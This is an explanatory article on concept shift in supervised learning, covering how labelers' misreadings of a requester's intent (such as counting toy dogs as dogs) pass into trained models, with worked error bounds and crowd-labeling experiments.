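# When labelers misunderstand the task: concept shift between what a requester intends and what a model learns

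## Requesters, labelers and the concept a model is meant to learn

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the model, learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones. The labels often come from someone other than the person who needs the model. A carmaker that wants its software to recognize animals on the road pays other people, perhaps through another company, to mark the photographs that show an animal. If these people misunderstand what the carmaker wants, they sort the photographs by a different rule, and the model learns that rule. This causes a concept shift, which means that for some inputs the label treated as correct in training is wrong in use. The problem is easy to miss because the model can still score well on its tests.

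### How a model learns from labels

Each training example consists of an input and a label. The input is the thing to sort, such as a photograph, an email or a sound clip, and the label is the answer the model should give for it, such as "dog" or "no dog" for a photograph and "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A computer receives a photograph as numbers. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a color picture of 200 by 200 pixels is 120,000 numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. Nobody can write a formula by hand that reliably turns these numbers into "dog" or "no dog", so supervised learning fits a formula to examples instead.

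The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the textbook compares to knobs. Training starts with the knobs at random settings, so the first answers are worthless. The training program takes some labeled examples, compares the model's answers with the labels, turns each knob a little in the direction that brings the two closer, and repeats this until the answers are good enough. For sorting tasks, the natural measure of closeness is the error rate, the share of examples on which answer and label disagree, though training usually uses a substitute because the error rate is hard to optimize directly. Both measures compare the model's answers with the labels, and no step of the procedure takes into account why anybody wanted the model.

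A model might reach a low error rate by memorizing its training examples, and would then fail on new ones. Developers therefore set aside some of the labeled examples as a test set and measure the model on them after training. *Dive into Deep Learning* compares the training score to a practice exam and the test score to the final. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual criterion of success, that if accuracy is high on both sets, the model generalizes and "we have achieved our training goal". Developers then deploy the model, which means it is used on new inputs for its intended purpose.

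This criterion relies on the test labels being correct. Developers normally create a test set by splitting one labeled collection in two, so the same people labeled both parts from the same instructions. In the exam analogy, the practice papers and the final share an answer key, so a student who learns a mistake from the key gets full marks for repeating it.

Some labels can be taken from existing records. Hospital records, for example, show whether a patient died within the year, and nobody has to decide what "died" means. Photographs of dogs have no such record, so a person or an AI system has to look at each picture and judge it using some idea of what counts as a dog.

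### Who wants the labels and who assigns them

Amazon defined a requester on Mechanical Turk, its online marketplace for small jobs, as the company, organization or person that posted a task, and a worker as the person who performed it. More broadly, a requester is anyone who needs a model and commissions labels for it, and a labeler is the person or AI system that assigns those labels. Researchers also call labelers annotators, raters or crowd workers.

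The most obvious reason to separate requesters from labelers is the volume of work. ImageNet, a photograph collection that much computer vision research relies on, holds 14,197,122 images for 21,841 concepts, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). One person spending two seconds on each image, eight hours a day, would need almost a thousand working days to look at them all. ImageNet's creators hired workers on Mechanical Turk to check the images, but the team behind PASCAL, another image collection, did its labeling in-house.

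Price is the other reason. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that the site opened in 2005, had more than 500,000 workers at its peak and typically paid them a few cents per task. A notice from Amazon (2026) gives September 30, 2026 as the date of the site's permanent closure. Requesters and labelers are still separate groups. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* describes how AI companies now tend to hire specialized vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts. These experts can tell a wolf from a husky, but they can't work out from their knowledge of animals whether a particular client wants wolves to count.

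*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of work inside two annotation companies, found that labeling followed the client's requirements in every project observed. Annotators and managers generally presumed that clients knew exactly how to label the data, because clients had the decisive information about the product and the business plan behind it. That presumption is sensible, but it means that the people who label the data are not the ones who know how it should be labeled.

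Several firms can stand between the requester and the labelers. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes that work on automated driving. In that industry, a carmaker sets requirements, suppliers turn them into projects, and an annotation company may do the labeling. Some interviewees reported that annotators often did not know what the labels were for. One had heard annotators say they could do the job better if they knew what the data would be used to train.

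Requesters give labelers instructions, which contain the question and sometimes definitions of the labels or examples with the correct answers. Some requesters post a single question, while others write long guidelines. A perception expert at a data annotation company, interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues, objected to making annotators read 140 pages before they can understand their guidelines. Published work seldom shows how common each kind is. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) checked 74 papers that applied machine learning to social data and found that 32 described definitions or examples for the labelers, 7 described nothing beyond the text of the question, and 35 gave too little information to tell. Some of those 35 teams may have written excellent instructions but left them out of the paper.

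*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) surveyed professional annotators at five companies and kept 298 usable answers. The annotators identified poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating, which half of them named, and poor images. This ranking deserves some caution, because annotators may prefer to blame the client. Good instructions are also hard for requesters to write. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) notes that writing comprehensive guidelines is often prohibitive, even for concepts that seem simple.

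Training a model on other people's labels involves delegation. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want from it. The brief likens the difficulty to the principal–agent problem, long studied in economics, in which the person who takes on a task understands it differently from the person who assigned it, or has other incentives. Labeling involves two handovers. The requester explains the task to the labelers, who convey it to the model through their answers. The brief gives traffic lights in an online "prove you are human" test as an example of something a designer can easily describe precisely. Even that may be optimistic, since it can be unclear whether the pole counts as part of the traffic light.

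### "Is there a dog in this image?"

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) uses this question as its example of a task that looks too simple to go wrong, and later reports an experiment with crowd workers based on it. The question leaves open whether a wolf counts as a dog, whether the animal has to be real or can be a depiction or a wax sculpture, and whether a dog only partly in the frame counts. The answers depend on who is asking. A requester who trains a self-driving car might care only about animals to avoid, while one who builds product search for an online shop might want to include toys in the shape of dogs. These two requesters, and a dog breeder who wants to sort photographs of living domestic dogs, might answer as follows.

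| Photograph | Maker of self-driving cars | Toy shop | Dog breeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Yes: an animal to avoid | No | No: a different animal |
| Toy dog | No | Yes: it is for sale | No |
| Statue of a dog | No: it will not run into the road | Yes, if the shop sells figurines | No |
| Cartoon dog | No | Yes, on a puzzle or a lunch box | No |

Which of these answers is correct depends on what the requester needs. The carmaker wants a wolf marked "yes" whether or not zoologists consider it the same species as a dog. The carmaker may not have thought through every answer in its own column, though. Its cars also need to avoid a statue that has fallen off a truck into the lane, and somebody has to decide whether the dog detector or another part of the software should handle that.

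Pradhan and colleagues compare labeling to a web search. Someone who types "apple" may mean the fruit or the company, and the quality of the results depends on how well they match what the person meant, however little the person typed. Requesters likewise judge labelers by how well the labels match what the requester intended, even if the instructions expressed it badly.

Categories other than dogs raise the same problem. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) spent months relabeling the 1,000-category portion of ImageNet that researchers use to compare models. Their annotators kept returning to questions such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team added a mark for toys, drawings and other imitations because the category names alone did not decide such cases.

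### Three rules that are easy to take for one

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) defines a concept as "the abstract notion of the target class a person is labeling for", such as spam email. In practice, a concept can be treated as a rule that gives an answer for each input. Any project with separate requesters and labelers involves at least two concepts, the requester's and the labelers'. Training adds another rule, which the model learns from the labels and nobody wrote.

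The intended concept is the rule that the requester wants the model to follow. For the carmaker, the rule might be to say yes to any living animal of roughly this shape, including wolves and foxes. The requester may never have put the rule into words, and may discover parts of it only after seeing a photograph that is hard to label.

The applied concept is the rule that the labelers actually follow. Suppose they read "Is there a dog in this image?" and decide that anything that looks like a dog counts, alive or not, and that other animals do not, which is a fair reading of the question. Labelers following this rule give the answer the carmaker wants for a terrier crossing a street and for an empty parking lot, but the opposite answer for the wolf, the toy, the statue and the cartoon. Inputs for which the intended and applied concepts give different answers are called disputed cases. A case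 can be disputed in this sense even if the labelers all agree with one another and the requester never sees the picture.

The trained model follows its own rule, which exists only in its parameters. Training fits this rule to the labels, so it will come close to the applied concept where examples are plentiful. The two may still differ elsewhere. The model may have overfitted, or the training data may contain no robot dogs, in which case the labels don't determine how the model will classify one.

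Labels also reflect the procedure that produced them. To build ImageNet, its makers searched the internet for pictures of a category and then asked workers whether the category was present. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph whose only original label is "computer mouse", although they also marked a keyboard, a desk, a phone and several other objects in it. The label is correct, but only the search term explains why it names the mouse and not the desk. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) argues that the label on such a picture is one of many equally valid descriptions, and that the choice among them reflects quirks of the labeling process more than the content of the image. To be scored as correct on these pictures, a model in effect has to predict the search term. Other labels are wrong. Volkov and colleagues put the share at about 12% of the originals, judged against category definitions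 that they had partly rewritten as they worked.

Suppose the carmaker's collection includes a test set of 10,000 photographs, and 600 of them have labels that break the carmaker's own rule. The labelers marked 500 photographs of toys, statues and cartoons "dog", and 100 photographs of wolves and foxes "no dog". A model that reproduces every label scores 100%, but by the carmaker's rule it is right on 9,400 photographs and wrong on the other 600. Neither the training nor the test score reveals these errors, because both compare the model's answers only with the labels, without checking the labels against what the carmaker wanted. Training the model to fit the labels more closely makes it wrong more often on those 600 photographs.

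## Concept shift when nothing has changed over time

The carmaker's labelers mark toy dogs as dogs, and the carmaker later counts the same answers as errors. Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the examples a model learns from and the situation in which people use it. Researchers sort these differences by what differs, because a remedy for one kind can be useless for another.

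### What can differ between training and use

Statisticians describe a source of labeled examples by a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of drawing input x together with label y. It is the product of two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given input, so it serves as the labeling rule. If a photograph has only one correct label, P(y|x) is 1 for that label and 0 for every other.

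Concept shift means that P(y|x) differs between training and use. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates it with the names of soft drinks in the United States, which vary by region. A model trained where people say "soda" gives the wrong word where people say "pop".

Covariate shift means that P(x) differs while P(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input feature). In the textbook's example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs and is then used to sort cartoons. The labeling rule, P(y|x), stays the same only if a cartoon dog still counts as a dog, which the textbook assumes but the carmaker would dispute.

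Label shift means that P(y) differs, so some classes are more or less common, while P(x|y), the mix of inputs within each class, stays the same. The textbook gives the example of diagnosis from symptoms. When flu season starts, more patients have the flu, but the flu causes the same symptoms as in any other month.

The flu also complicates the definition of concept shift. If half of all feverish patients have the flu in January and a tenth have it in July, then P(flu | fever) has changed even though what people mean by "flu" hasn't. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) deal with this in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* by tracking four distributions, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x). In their scheme, P(y|x) can change under both label shift and concept shift, but of the two, only concept shift changes P(x|y). The complication disappears when each input has a single right answer, because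 a change in how common dogs are doesn't affect whether a particular input is a dog or a toy.

Names vary so much between authors that the formulas are a safer guide. In their survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) use "label shift" for a change in P(y|x) with P(x) fixed, and add that others call it concept shift. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) define "semantic shift", their other name for concept shift, as a change in P(y|x), but they mostly have new classes in mind, such as a fox shown to a model that knows only cats and dogs. González and colleagues use "prior probability shift" for what the textbook calls label shift, and list seven other names for it.

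### Two rules for the same photographs

Suppose 32% of the photographs in the carmaker's collection show a living dog and 8% show a toy or statue of a dog. The labelers count toys and statues as dogs, but the carmaker does not. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that they agree about everything else and that the cars later photograph the same mix of things.

| | By the labelers' rule (training) | By the carmaker's rule (use) |
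|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs that show a toy or statue, part of P(x) | 8% | 8% |
| Chance that the right label for a toy or statue is "dog", P(y\|x) | 100% | 0% |
| Share of all photographs whose right label is "dog", P(y) | 40% | 32% |
| Share of toys and statues among the "dog" photographs, part of P(x\|y) | 20% | 0% |

P(x) is the same in both columns, and the other three distributions differ. González and colleagues give this pattern for concept shift. Their illustration also has the same structure as this example. Each class consists of subclasses, and one subclass switches class, for instance when documents relevant to somebody's search stop being relevant. Here the subclass that switches is toys and statues.

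The labelers understood the question the same way from the first photograph to the last, and the carmaker never changed its mind, so it may seem odd to call this a shift. The textbook's account encourages this doubt because it introduces concept shift as a change in the definitions of labels, and its examples, which are diagnostic criteria for mental illness, fashions and job titles, all change over the years.

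However, the formula does not involve time. It compares the distribution that produced the training examples with the distribution used to judge success, and the two can differ at the same moment. For example, people in different regions use different words for a soft drink. Webb, Lee and colleagues study change over time, which they call concept drift. They treat concept shift as a related but separate problem, in which a model learned from one distribution has to work on data from another.

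Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, describes the case closest to the carmaker's. He notes that concept shift can result from a mismatch between annotators, such as professional translators who follow slightly different conventions. Following Widmer and Kubat, he attributes this to an unknown context, such as a different education, that gives the two translators mildly different definitions of the task. Hupkes and colleagues also list disagreement between annotators among the causes. Like the two translators, the carmaker and its labelers define the task differently, in their case because the labelers don't know what the photographs are for.

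When two translators disagree, it may be that neither is right. Hupkes and colleagues point out that when the same example has contradictory labels in training and testing, it is unclear which answer should count as good generalization. But when a requester has commissioned the labels for a purpose, the requester can decide which answer counts, at least for the photographs on which they have a view.

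The right-hand column of the table makes sense even though photographs taken by a car on the road come without labels. P(y|x) in use is the set of right answers for those photographs, whether or not anybody writes them down. Any claim about how often the model is wrong on the road assumes that such answers exist. If the carmaker has never considered robot dogs, P(y|x) in use is undefined for photographs of them until somebody decides what the right answer is.

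One could also describe the case without any shift, by saying that only the carmaker's rule is correct and that the training labels contain errors. The arithmetic below is the same under either description. But "errors" suggests random noise, whereas these labels are wrong on one recognizable kind of photograph and right on the rest.

### What a test score leaves open

Let d(f, g) be the probability that two rules f and g give different labels to a photograph drawn at random from P(x). Call the model h, the applied concept a and the intended concept c. The test set measures d(h, a), the model's disagreement with the labels. The carmaker needs to know d(h, c). The remaining quantity, d(a, c), is the share of disputed cases. The three are related by

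|d(a, c) − d(h, a)| ≤ d(h, c) ≤ d(h, a) + d(a, c).

The proof takes two lines:

1. Wherever h and c differ, either h differs from a or a differs from c, since otherwise all three would agree. Hence d(h, c) ≤ d(h, a) + d(a, c).
2. The same argument gives d(a, c) ≤ d(h, a) + d(h, c) and d(h, a) ≤ d(a, c) + d(h, c). Moving one term across in each gives the left-hand side.

Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality, because a direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third.

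In the carmaker's collection, d(a, c) is 8%. If the model disagrees with the labelers on 2% of photographs, it scores 98% on their test set. Its error under the carmaker's rule is then between 8 − 2 = 6% and 8 + 2 = 10%, which is three to five times the 2% error measured on the test set.

Where the error falls in this range depends on which photographs make up the 2%. When the model's answer for a toy differs from the label, the answer is "no dog", which is correct under the carmaker's rule. The error is therefore 6% if all the differences are on toys and statues, and 10% if none are. If the model differs from the labels equally often on every kind of photograph, it is wrong on 98% of the toys and statues and on 2% of everything else, for a total error of 7.84% + 1.84% = 9.68%.

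The left-hand side of the inequality is a lower limit on the model's error rate under the carmaker's rule. If the model differed from its labels on 8% of photographs, this limit would be zero, and the model could in principle follow the carmaker's rule perfectly by differing on exactly the toys and statues. But training reduces d(h, a), and as d(h, a) falls below 8%, the limit rises. A better test score then means a higher minimum error rate under the carmaker's rule.

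Leaving one sentence out of the instructions could produce a gap of 8% or more. González and colleagues use Amazon reviews rated from one to five stars and choose a cut-off to divide them into positive and negative examples. Of their 7.8 million book reviews, 9.4% have three stars and 16.0% have four. If the requester wants only reviews with four or more stars to count as positive, and the labelers also include those with three, their rules differ on 9.4% of the reviews. If the requester wants only five-star reviews to count and the labelers also include those with four, their rules differ on 16.0%.

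Labelers may also disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of them count toys and statues as dogs, and the requester records one labeler's answer for each photograph. Labels then contradict the carmaker's rule on 70% of the 8%, or 5.6% of all photographs. A majority vote among many such labelers would raise the figure to almost 8%. The inequality still holds if the rules give probabilities instead of a yes or no and d is the average difference between the two rules.

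### When the photographs change as well

So far, the cars have photographed the same mix of things as in the training collection. Suppose the company now installs the detector in delivery robots for a shopping center, where 40% of photographs show toys or statues, so the share of disputed cases, d(a, c), is 40%. If the model still matches the labelers' rule on 98% of photographs, its error by the carmaker's rule is between 38% and 42%. It would still score 98% on a new test set that the same labelers prepared in the shopping center.

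The condition about copying the labelers' rule matters because the model's error depends on where it departs from the labels. Suppose only the mix has changed, so that toys and statues look like the old ones and so do the other photographs. The model then departs from the labels at its old rate within each group. If its 2% of departures had been spread evenly, it again departs on 2% of photographs, and its error by the carmaker's rule is 40.4%. If they had all been on toys and statues, the model was contradicting the labels on a quarter of that group. In the shopping center, that would amount to 10% of all photographs, and its error by the carmaker's rule would be 30%. If none had been on toys and statues, the error would be about 41.3%.

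Covariate shift and concept shift occur together in this example. The change in P(x) brought more photographs on which the misunderstanding matters, but it did not cause the misunderstanding.

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a labeling function. They give an error bound that covers differences in both.

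 The model learns in a source domain and works in a target domain. Here the source pairs the collected photographs with the applied concept, and the target pairs the photographs taken in use with the intended concept. Their first theorem holds for any model h:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + d₁(Dₛ, Dₜ) + min{ Eₛ|fₛ − fₜ| , Eₜ|fₛ − fₜ| }

On the left is the model's error in the target domain. The terms on the right are:

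- εₛ(h), the model's error in the source domain, which the labelers' test set estimates;
- d₁(Dₛ, Dₜ), which measures how far the inputs differ. It is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs;
- the difference between the labeling functions, averaged over the source inputs or the target inputs, whichever gives the smaller number.

If the inputs are the same in both domains, the middle term is zero and the bound becomes the right-hand half of the triangle inequality. For the carmaker, the bound is 2% + 8% = 10%.

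For the shopping center, toys and statues go from 8% to 40% of photographs, a gap of 32 points, so d₁ is 64%. The labeling functions differ on 8% of the source inputs and 40% of the target inputs, and the bound uses the smaller figure. The bound is therefore 2% + 64% + 8% = 74%, which holds but is far above the actual error. For yes-or-no rules, half of d₁ is enough, because the photographs on which two such rules disagree form a single set. This lowers the bound to 42%.

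Ben-David and colleagues expect the term for differing labeling functions "to be small", and they devote most of their paper to the difference between inputs. This fits their opening example of adapting a spam filter from current users to a new group, where they assume that users generally agree on what spam is. Assuming such agreement is reasonable for many adaptation problems, but when labelers have misunderstood the task, the difference between labeling functions is what causes the problem.

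Their second theorem replaces d₁ with a measure that researchers can estimate from unlabeled inputs. The disagreement between the rules then enters through λ, the smallest combined error across the two domains that any available model achieves. Any model's yes-or-no answer on a disputed photograph is wrong by one rule or the other, so if the two domains share the same photographs, λ is at least d(a, c), or 8% for the carmaker.

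The carmaker cannot calculate λ from unlabeled photographs, because the calculation requires the carmaker's own answers. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the inputs stay exactly the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog" and every "dog" label becomes "cat". Someone who sees only the inputs could not tell that anything had changed. The carmaker has a similar problem if it only monitors its cars, because they photograph the same mix of things as before and the model answers "dog" about as often as it did on the test set.

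### What more training data changes

More examples from the same labelers usually bring the model closer to the labelers' rule. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) states a version of the bound that includes the term 2C√(VC(H)/n), where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant and VC(H) measures how flexible the family of models is. Quadrupling the number of examples halves this term, but no number of examples reduces the term for the difference between the labeling functions, because it does not contain n.

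Suppose more data cuts the rate at which the carmaker's model departs from its labels from 2% to 0.5%. Its error rate under the carmaker's rule, which could have been anywhere from 6% to 10%, must now be between 7.5% and 8.5%. If the model reproduces the labelers' rule perfectly, the error rate is exactly 8%. More data therefore lowers the error of a model that started at 10% but raises it for one that started at 6%, because that model learns to label as dogs the toys it used to reject.

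A larger test set is no better at exposing the problem. About 10,000 examples are enough, by the textbook's calculation, to estimate a model's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, but that precision only makes the carmaker more certain of the 98% figure.

The standard correction for covariate shift can even do harm. It weights each training example by how common that kind of input is in use relative to training. For the shopping center, each toy or statue would get a weight of 0.40/0.08 = 5, and every other photograph about 0.65. The method relies on P(y|x) being the same in training and in use. Here it isn't, so the correction would give five times as much weight to the labels that the carmaker considers wrong.

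Hupkes and colleagues also describe adding a marker to the input to identify the context. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but can be praise in a mascara review, and a model given the product type can learn both meanings. This works if the training data contain examples from both contexts. The carmaker's collection contains only the labelers' answers, so a model would have no examples from which to learn what a marker for "the carmaker's rule" means.

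Labels that follow the intended concept can change the outcome. González and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning method because the change lies outside the learning procedure. They conclude that the model needs another phase of learning, possibly from newly labeled examples. Ben-David and colleagues study how to combine a small set of target labels with a large set of source labels. They train a model to minimize α times the error on the target labels plus 1 − α times the error on the source labels. In their sentiment classification experiments, intermediate values of α did better than using either set alone or weighting every example equally.

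If both sets had the same mix of photographs and were large enough, a model flexible enough to fit either rule would start to reject toys once α exceeded one half, because contradicting the carmaker's labels would then be penalized more than contradicting the labelers'. This is harder with a small set. If the carmaker labels 100 randomly chosen photographs itself, only about eight will show a toy or a statue.

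## How the intended concept is lost on the way to the labels

The 8% gap between the carmaker's rule and its labelers' rule could arise when the carmaker defines the concept or writes the instructions, or when the labelers read the instructions and choose an answer, even if everybody works carefully.

### The requester has not settled the concept

In the earlier calculations, the carmaker had a fixed rule for toys and statues. But a person's idea of a class can change as they label. Kulesza and colleagues call this concept evolution. Somebody collecting web pages about travel might accept a museum's page early and reject a similar one an hour later, after seeing what else is in the collection. The first label stays in the data unless the person goes back and changes it.

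Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments on the problem, and Amershi, a member of the team, presented figures from this work in a 2016 talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*. Nine machine learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert's two answers matched on 81.7% of the pages (with a standard deviation of 6.8 points across experts), so the average expert contradicted their own earlier answer on about 37 pages.

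Some of these contradictions must be slips of attention. But an expert who keeps the same rule and only slips should switch from "yes" to "no" about as often as from "no" to "yes". A chi-square test of symmetry found a significant imbalance for six of the nine experts, so their rules had probably become stricter or looser in the four weeks between sessions. The other three may have made only slips, or their changes of mind may have balanced out.

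The 81.7% figure depends on how many borderline pages the collection contained, so it is weak evidence of how much requesters change their minds in general. But it complicates measuring labelers against the intended concept, because if a requester's answers differ on 18% of pages between two sessions, labelers who faithfully follow the first version will be marked wrong on some pages when judged by the second.

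Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labeling, a tool that lets people create named groups within the two bins that ordinary labeling software offers, such as "cat" and "not cat". In Amershi's example, the groups include "lions" and "cat poster". People can later move, merge or split groups, so someone who changes their mind about lions can move that group in one step instead of searching through hundreds of old answers. An assisted version also recommends a group for each new item.

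Amershi reports that people revised their labels more and labeled more consistently with structured labeling than with ordinary labeling, and that they preferred it. More revision is a good sign because people whose concept has changed need to correct their earlier labels. The differences in consistency, number of groups and number of revisions all had p-values below 0.04, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but p-values don't measure how large the differences were. Consistency is also a limited goal, since a carmaker could sort every statue into the same group and still put that group in the wrong category for its cars.

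Concepts more abstract than cats are harder to define. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations of "reasoning", "fairness" or "creativity" in AI systems often lack a step they call systematization, which means turning a broad idea into an explicit, structured account that somebody could measure. A requester who skips this step and asks labelers whether an answer is "creative" leaves them to decide what the word means.

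### The instructions leave out cases that seemed obvious

A requester with a settled concept still has to write it down, and instructions can't cover every case. Some cases don't need a mention, such as whether a photograph of an airplane shows a dog. But requesters use their own concept to decide which cases to mention, so they are likely to leave out those where they cannot imagine another answer. Pradhan and colleagues add that requesters may be in a hurry, think the task is self-explanatory, or not know the subject well enough to notice that it is unclear whether a wolf counts as a dog.

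Chang and colleagues point out that incomplete guidelines lead workers to interpret a concept differently, and that the usual quality controls, screening workers or looking for signs of poor work, do not help. These controls can lead a requester to reject honest work by someone who read a vague question in an unexpected way.

Organizations that employ trusted annotators have a slower method. Pradhan and colleagues describe the practice of the Linguistic Data Consortium, where annotators label part of the data, discuss the cases on which they disagree, update the guidelines and start again. For crowd workers, who usually work alone and never speak to the requester, Pradhan and colleagues designed a lighter procedure with three stages:

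1. In the "find" stage, workers read the question and search the internet for pictures whose correct answer is unclear. They attach a short tag to each, such as "toy dog".
2. In the "resolve" stage, the requester goes through these pictures and marks the useful ones "yes" or "no".
3. In the "label" stage, the software adds these answers to the instructions, and workers label the actual data. The requester can check a sample and repeat the first two stages if the labels are still poor.

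The find stage relies on workers to notice cases that the requester overlooked, but in pilot tests workers had trouble understanding what "ambiguous examples" meant. The team showed them one, a toy dog, and some workers then submitted more toy dogs. Others submitted pictures that were ambiguous in general, like those an image search for "ambiguous image" returns, but had nothing to do with the question about dogs. The team then added to the instructions that examples had to differ from the one shown and be ambiguous for this particular question.

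Pradhan and colleagues then compared two versions of the find stage. In each version, 15 workers submitted one picture each. When workers saw what earlier workers had found, 14 of the 15 pictures were plausible examples of ambiguity, compared with 9 when they worked alone. Workers who saw earlier findings found 5 different ambiguities that seemed useful for labeling, and those who worked alone found 4, too small a difference to mean much.

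### A word has two meanings

Pradhan and colleagues were studying ambiguous instructions and had picked their question because it was ambiguous, but they still missed a standard meaning of a phrase in their own example. They had used "toy dog" only for children's toys. During the pilots, one worker submitted a photograph of a Chihuahua with that tag, which puzzled them until they learned that the phrase is also the name for small breeds such as Chihuahuas and Yorkshire terriers. Another worker submitted a picture of a man, which the team took for spam before realizing that he was Dog the Bounty Hunter, a reality television star.

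A labeler may hesitate over a case that the instructions omit. But if a phrase in the instructions has two meanings, the requester and the labeler can each be certain of a different one, so neither has a reason to ask.

To build the discovery into its main experiment, the team assembled 40 images in 11 categories, including ordinary dogs, small breeds, wolves and foxes, cartoons, stuffed toys, robots, statues and airplanes. It wrote three questions and gave each two hidden meanings, so each question had two answer keys. Workers on Mechanical Turk then answered under five kinds of instruction, with nine workers per image in each condition. They saw the question alone, with randomly chosen examples, or with clarifying examples from the resolve stage, shown as pictures, as tags or as both. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended meaning.

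| Question | Intended "yes" | No examples | Random examples | Clarifying pictures | Clarifying tags | Pictures and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog in this image? | Dogs, including small breeds | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Is there a dog in this image? | Dogs, wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Is there a fake dog in this image? | Wolves, foxes and other animals easily taken for dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
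| Is there a fake dog in this image? | Cartoons, toys, robots, statues and dog-shaped objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Is there a toy dog in this image? | Small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Is there a toy dog in this image? | Stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

In the "no examples" column, workers had the same information whichever meaning the team intended. Accuracy for "fake dog" was 78.7% when the team meant imitations and 47.8% when it meant wolves and foxes. Apart from chance differences between workers, the 31-point gap comes entirely from the answer key. A requester who saw 47.8%, which is slightly below chance, might conclude that the workers were careless, even though their answers were fairly good by the other key.

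The requesters, Pradhan and colleagues, seem to have been unsure which meaning of "fake dog" workers would find natural. They call wolves and foxes the "more intuitive" meaning when describing their design, but list it among the less intuitive ones when discussing the results. One of these descriptions may be a slip, and the workers' answers support the second.

Clarifying examples helped most where the intended meaning was unusual. Tags raised accuracy from 70.1% to 91.0% for the question about dogs that was meant to include wolves and foxes. For "toy dog" in the sense of children's toys, workers already got 92.9% right, so there was little room for improvement. Tags did better than pictures for all six meanings, perhaps because a tag such as "inanimate objects" gives the reason for a "no", which workers would have to guess from a picture of a bronze dog in a park. Tags alone did better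 than tags with pictures for four of the six meanings and slightly worse for the other two, though Pradhan and colleagues conclude that tags alone did better.

Random examples improved accuracy in five cases but lowered it from 70.1% to 66.4% for dogs, wolves and foxes. A drop of less than four points could be due to which workers took part, or it could be because random examples tend to be easy. An ordinary dog marked "yes" and an airplane marked "no" fit any reading of the question, so workers may take them as confirming their own reading.

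### Labelers fill the gap from habit

When the instructions don't cover a case, labelers have to use their own rule. Pradhan and colleagues break down the results by category for the question "Is there a dog in this image?", where wolves and foxes were meant to count as dogs. That intended rule is close to the carmaker's. The percentages are again the share of answers that matched the intended one.

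| Category | Intended answer | No examples | Random examples | Clarifying tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves, foxes and similar animals | Yes | 37.0 | 14.8 | 74.1 |
| Stuffed toys | No | 22.2 | 22.2 | 100.0 |
| Robots | No | 33.3 | 25.9 | 88.9 |
| Statues | No | 18.5 | 29.6 | 88.9 |
| Cartoons | No | 62.2 | 57.8 | 97.8 |
| Dog-shaped objects, such as a cloud | No | 74.1 | 59.3 | 100.0 |
| Miscellaneous, such as a hot dog | No | 88.9 | 82.2 | 80.0 |
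| Ordinary dogs | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.1 |

Without examples, most workers counted statues, robots and stuffed toys as dogs, and most did not count wolves. This is almost the rule the carmaker's imaginary labelers followed, except that most of these workers rejected cartoons. The workers had a fairly consistent idea of a dog that differed from the requester's. If they had been guessing, every row would have been near 50%.

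Workers who answered "no" for a wolf probably did so because they recognized it and knew that wolves are not dogs. Pradhan and colleagues instead suggest that workers found wolves and foxes difficult because telling them from dogs takes some knowledge of animals. But for this meaning of the question, "yes" was correct for both wolves and dogs, so a worker who mistook a wolf for a dog would still have answered correctly. Even with tags, about a quarter of the answers for wolves and foxes were still "no".

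In other categories, workers' habits led them to the labels the requester intended. The clarifying examples included a robot dog marked "no" but no stuffed toy, and workers still rejected stuffed toys. They had apparently inferred a broader rule about imitations, so a requester may not have to list every case. But the same tags did not help with the miscellaneous pictures, and a few workers who saw the tags began to reject ordinary dogs.

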